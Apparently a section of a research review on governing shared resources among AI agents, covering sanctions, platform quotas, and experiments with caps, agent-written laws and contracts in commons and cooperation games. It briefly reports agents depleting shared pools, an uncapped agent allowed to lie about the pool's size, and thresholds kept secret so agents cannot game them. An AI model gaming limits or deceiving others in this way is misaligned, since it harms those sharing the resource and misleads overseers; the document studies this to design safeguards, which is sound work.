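These patterns come from case studies, so following them doesn't guarantee success. Agents also differ from villagers in ways that matter for sanctions. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes graduated sanctions for agents that edit a shared knowledge base, points out that an agent without memory can't learn from a penalty. Slowing the agent down still contains the harm. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe another problem with leaving enforcement to the agents. An agent has to give something up to punish others, so each agent would prefer that another did it.

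Reid and colleagues build on Ostrom's work in their framework for agents from different organisations. An organisation that runs every agent can impose limits by itself. When several organisations share a platform, Reid and colleagues recommend an agreement that requires usage limits or sustainability goals, along with joint tests in simulation. The platform should enforce the limits through quotas, rationing or prices, and automatically slow or pause use when total use passes a threshold. They want the thresholds kept secret so that agents can't game them. Secrecy is hard to reconcile with Ostrom's condition that users help to make the rules, and it denies honest agents information they could use to plan.

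On the open internet, nobody can make all agents register or obey common rules. The owner of a single interface can still refuse requests, but no operator can stop a failure spreading through several companies' services.

### Experiments with caps, laws and contracts

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested a cap on a powerful agent. Four copies of a model shared a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to $120. Three agents could take at most $30 each per round. The fourth chose last, after seeing what the others had taken. In one version it had the same cap, and in another it could take everything that was left. The table shows how many rounds the pool lasted, averaged over five runs.

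| Model | With the cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| o3 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 | 1.0 |

The cap limited what the agent could do without changing its goal. The pool still often collapsed because the cap was too loose. Four agents taking $30 each would empty the pool at once. With a cap of $15 each, at least $60 would remain and grow back to $120, so the pool would survive with any model.

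In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents sharing a fishery set their own limits by proposing laws written as short programs. Software tested each proposal, the agents voted, and any law that passed applied to everyone automatically. When the lake could feed all five, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75%. With 40 runs per condition, this difference could still be due to chance once we account for the number of comparisons.

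When the lake could no longer feed everyone, lawmaking hardly helped, and only one run in 40 succeeded. A catch limit can stop overfishing, but it doesn't determine who goes without food. Agents often proposed removing a member but rarely approved it. Starting the group with a reserve of 100 units, which it could share out by law, raised the success rate to 27.5%.

Contracts change what agents gain from their choices. Suppose two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other agent 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other does. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, had six models propose and vote on such contracts in four games, with each told to maximise its own points. On a scale where 0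 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, average payoffs were:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Showing each player its partner's history, including whom that partner had faced | 0.23 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that plays for those who choose to use it | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

The researchers then simulated a population that shifted towards the more successful models. Payoffs rose to almost 1 with contracts, mediators or repeated play, but fell to 0.02 without any of them. This is the reverse of what happened to collective instructions in Willis and colleagues' simulation, because here cooperating also gave each agent a higher payoff. The games had only two or three players, and software enforced every contract perfectly. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) points out that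 between real companies, an outside authority would need to know what the agents had agreed.

### The costs of enforcement

A strict limit usually leaves capacity unused. Suppose ten agents share 20 units. Each agent has work in half of all periods, independently of the others, and uses its whole quota when it has work.

| Quota per agent | Average demand | Periods with overload |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0% |
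| 3 | 15 | 17% |
| 4 | 20 | 38% |

Only the quota of 2 guarantees no overload, and it wastes half the capacity. A scheduler that tracks which agents have work can avoid most of this waste. The back-off rule also wastes capacity, leaving about a fifth of the link unused over a full cycle in the two-sender example.

If every request passes through one proxy, a failure of that proxy can stop every agent. HiveMind runs its proxy on a single machine and has not yet tested a version spread over several. A false alarm also does damage, because the proxy shuts down for ten seconds and rejects requests that would have succeeded.

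Whoever sets the limits can favour its own agents or misreport how much there is to share. In another version of Borah's game, the uncapped agent announced the size of the pool before the others chose, and it could lie. This did not measurably change how long the pool lasted, but payoffs became less equal. In Rehm's fishery, letting one agent make the laws was not a clear solution either. When fish were scarce, 15% of groups with a single lawmaker succeeded, and the difference from majority voting could be due to chance.

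In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the enforcing program could impose only the penalties listed in a published rulebook, and it recorded each one in a log that allowed additions but no changes. Affected companies could use such a log to check whether the program had followed the rules, but they would still need a say in writing the rulebook.
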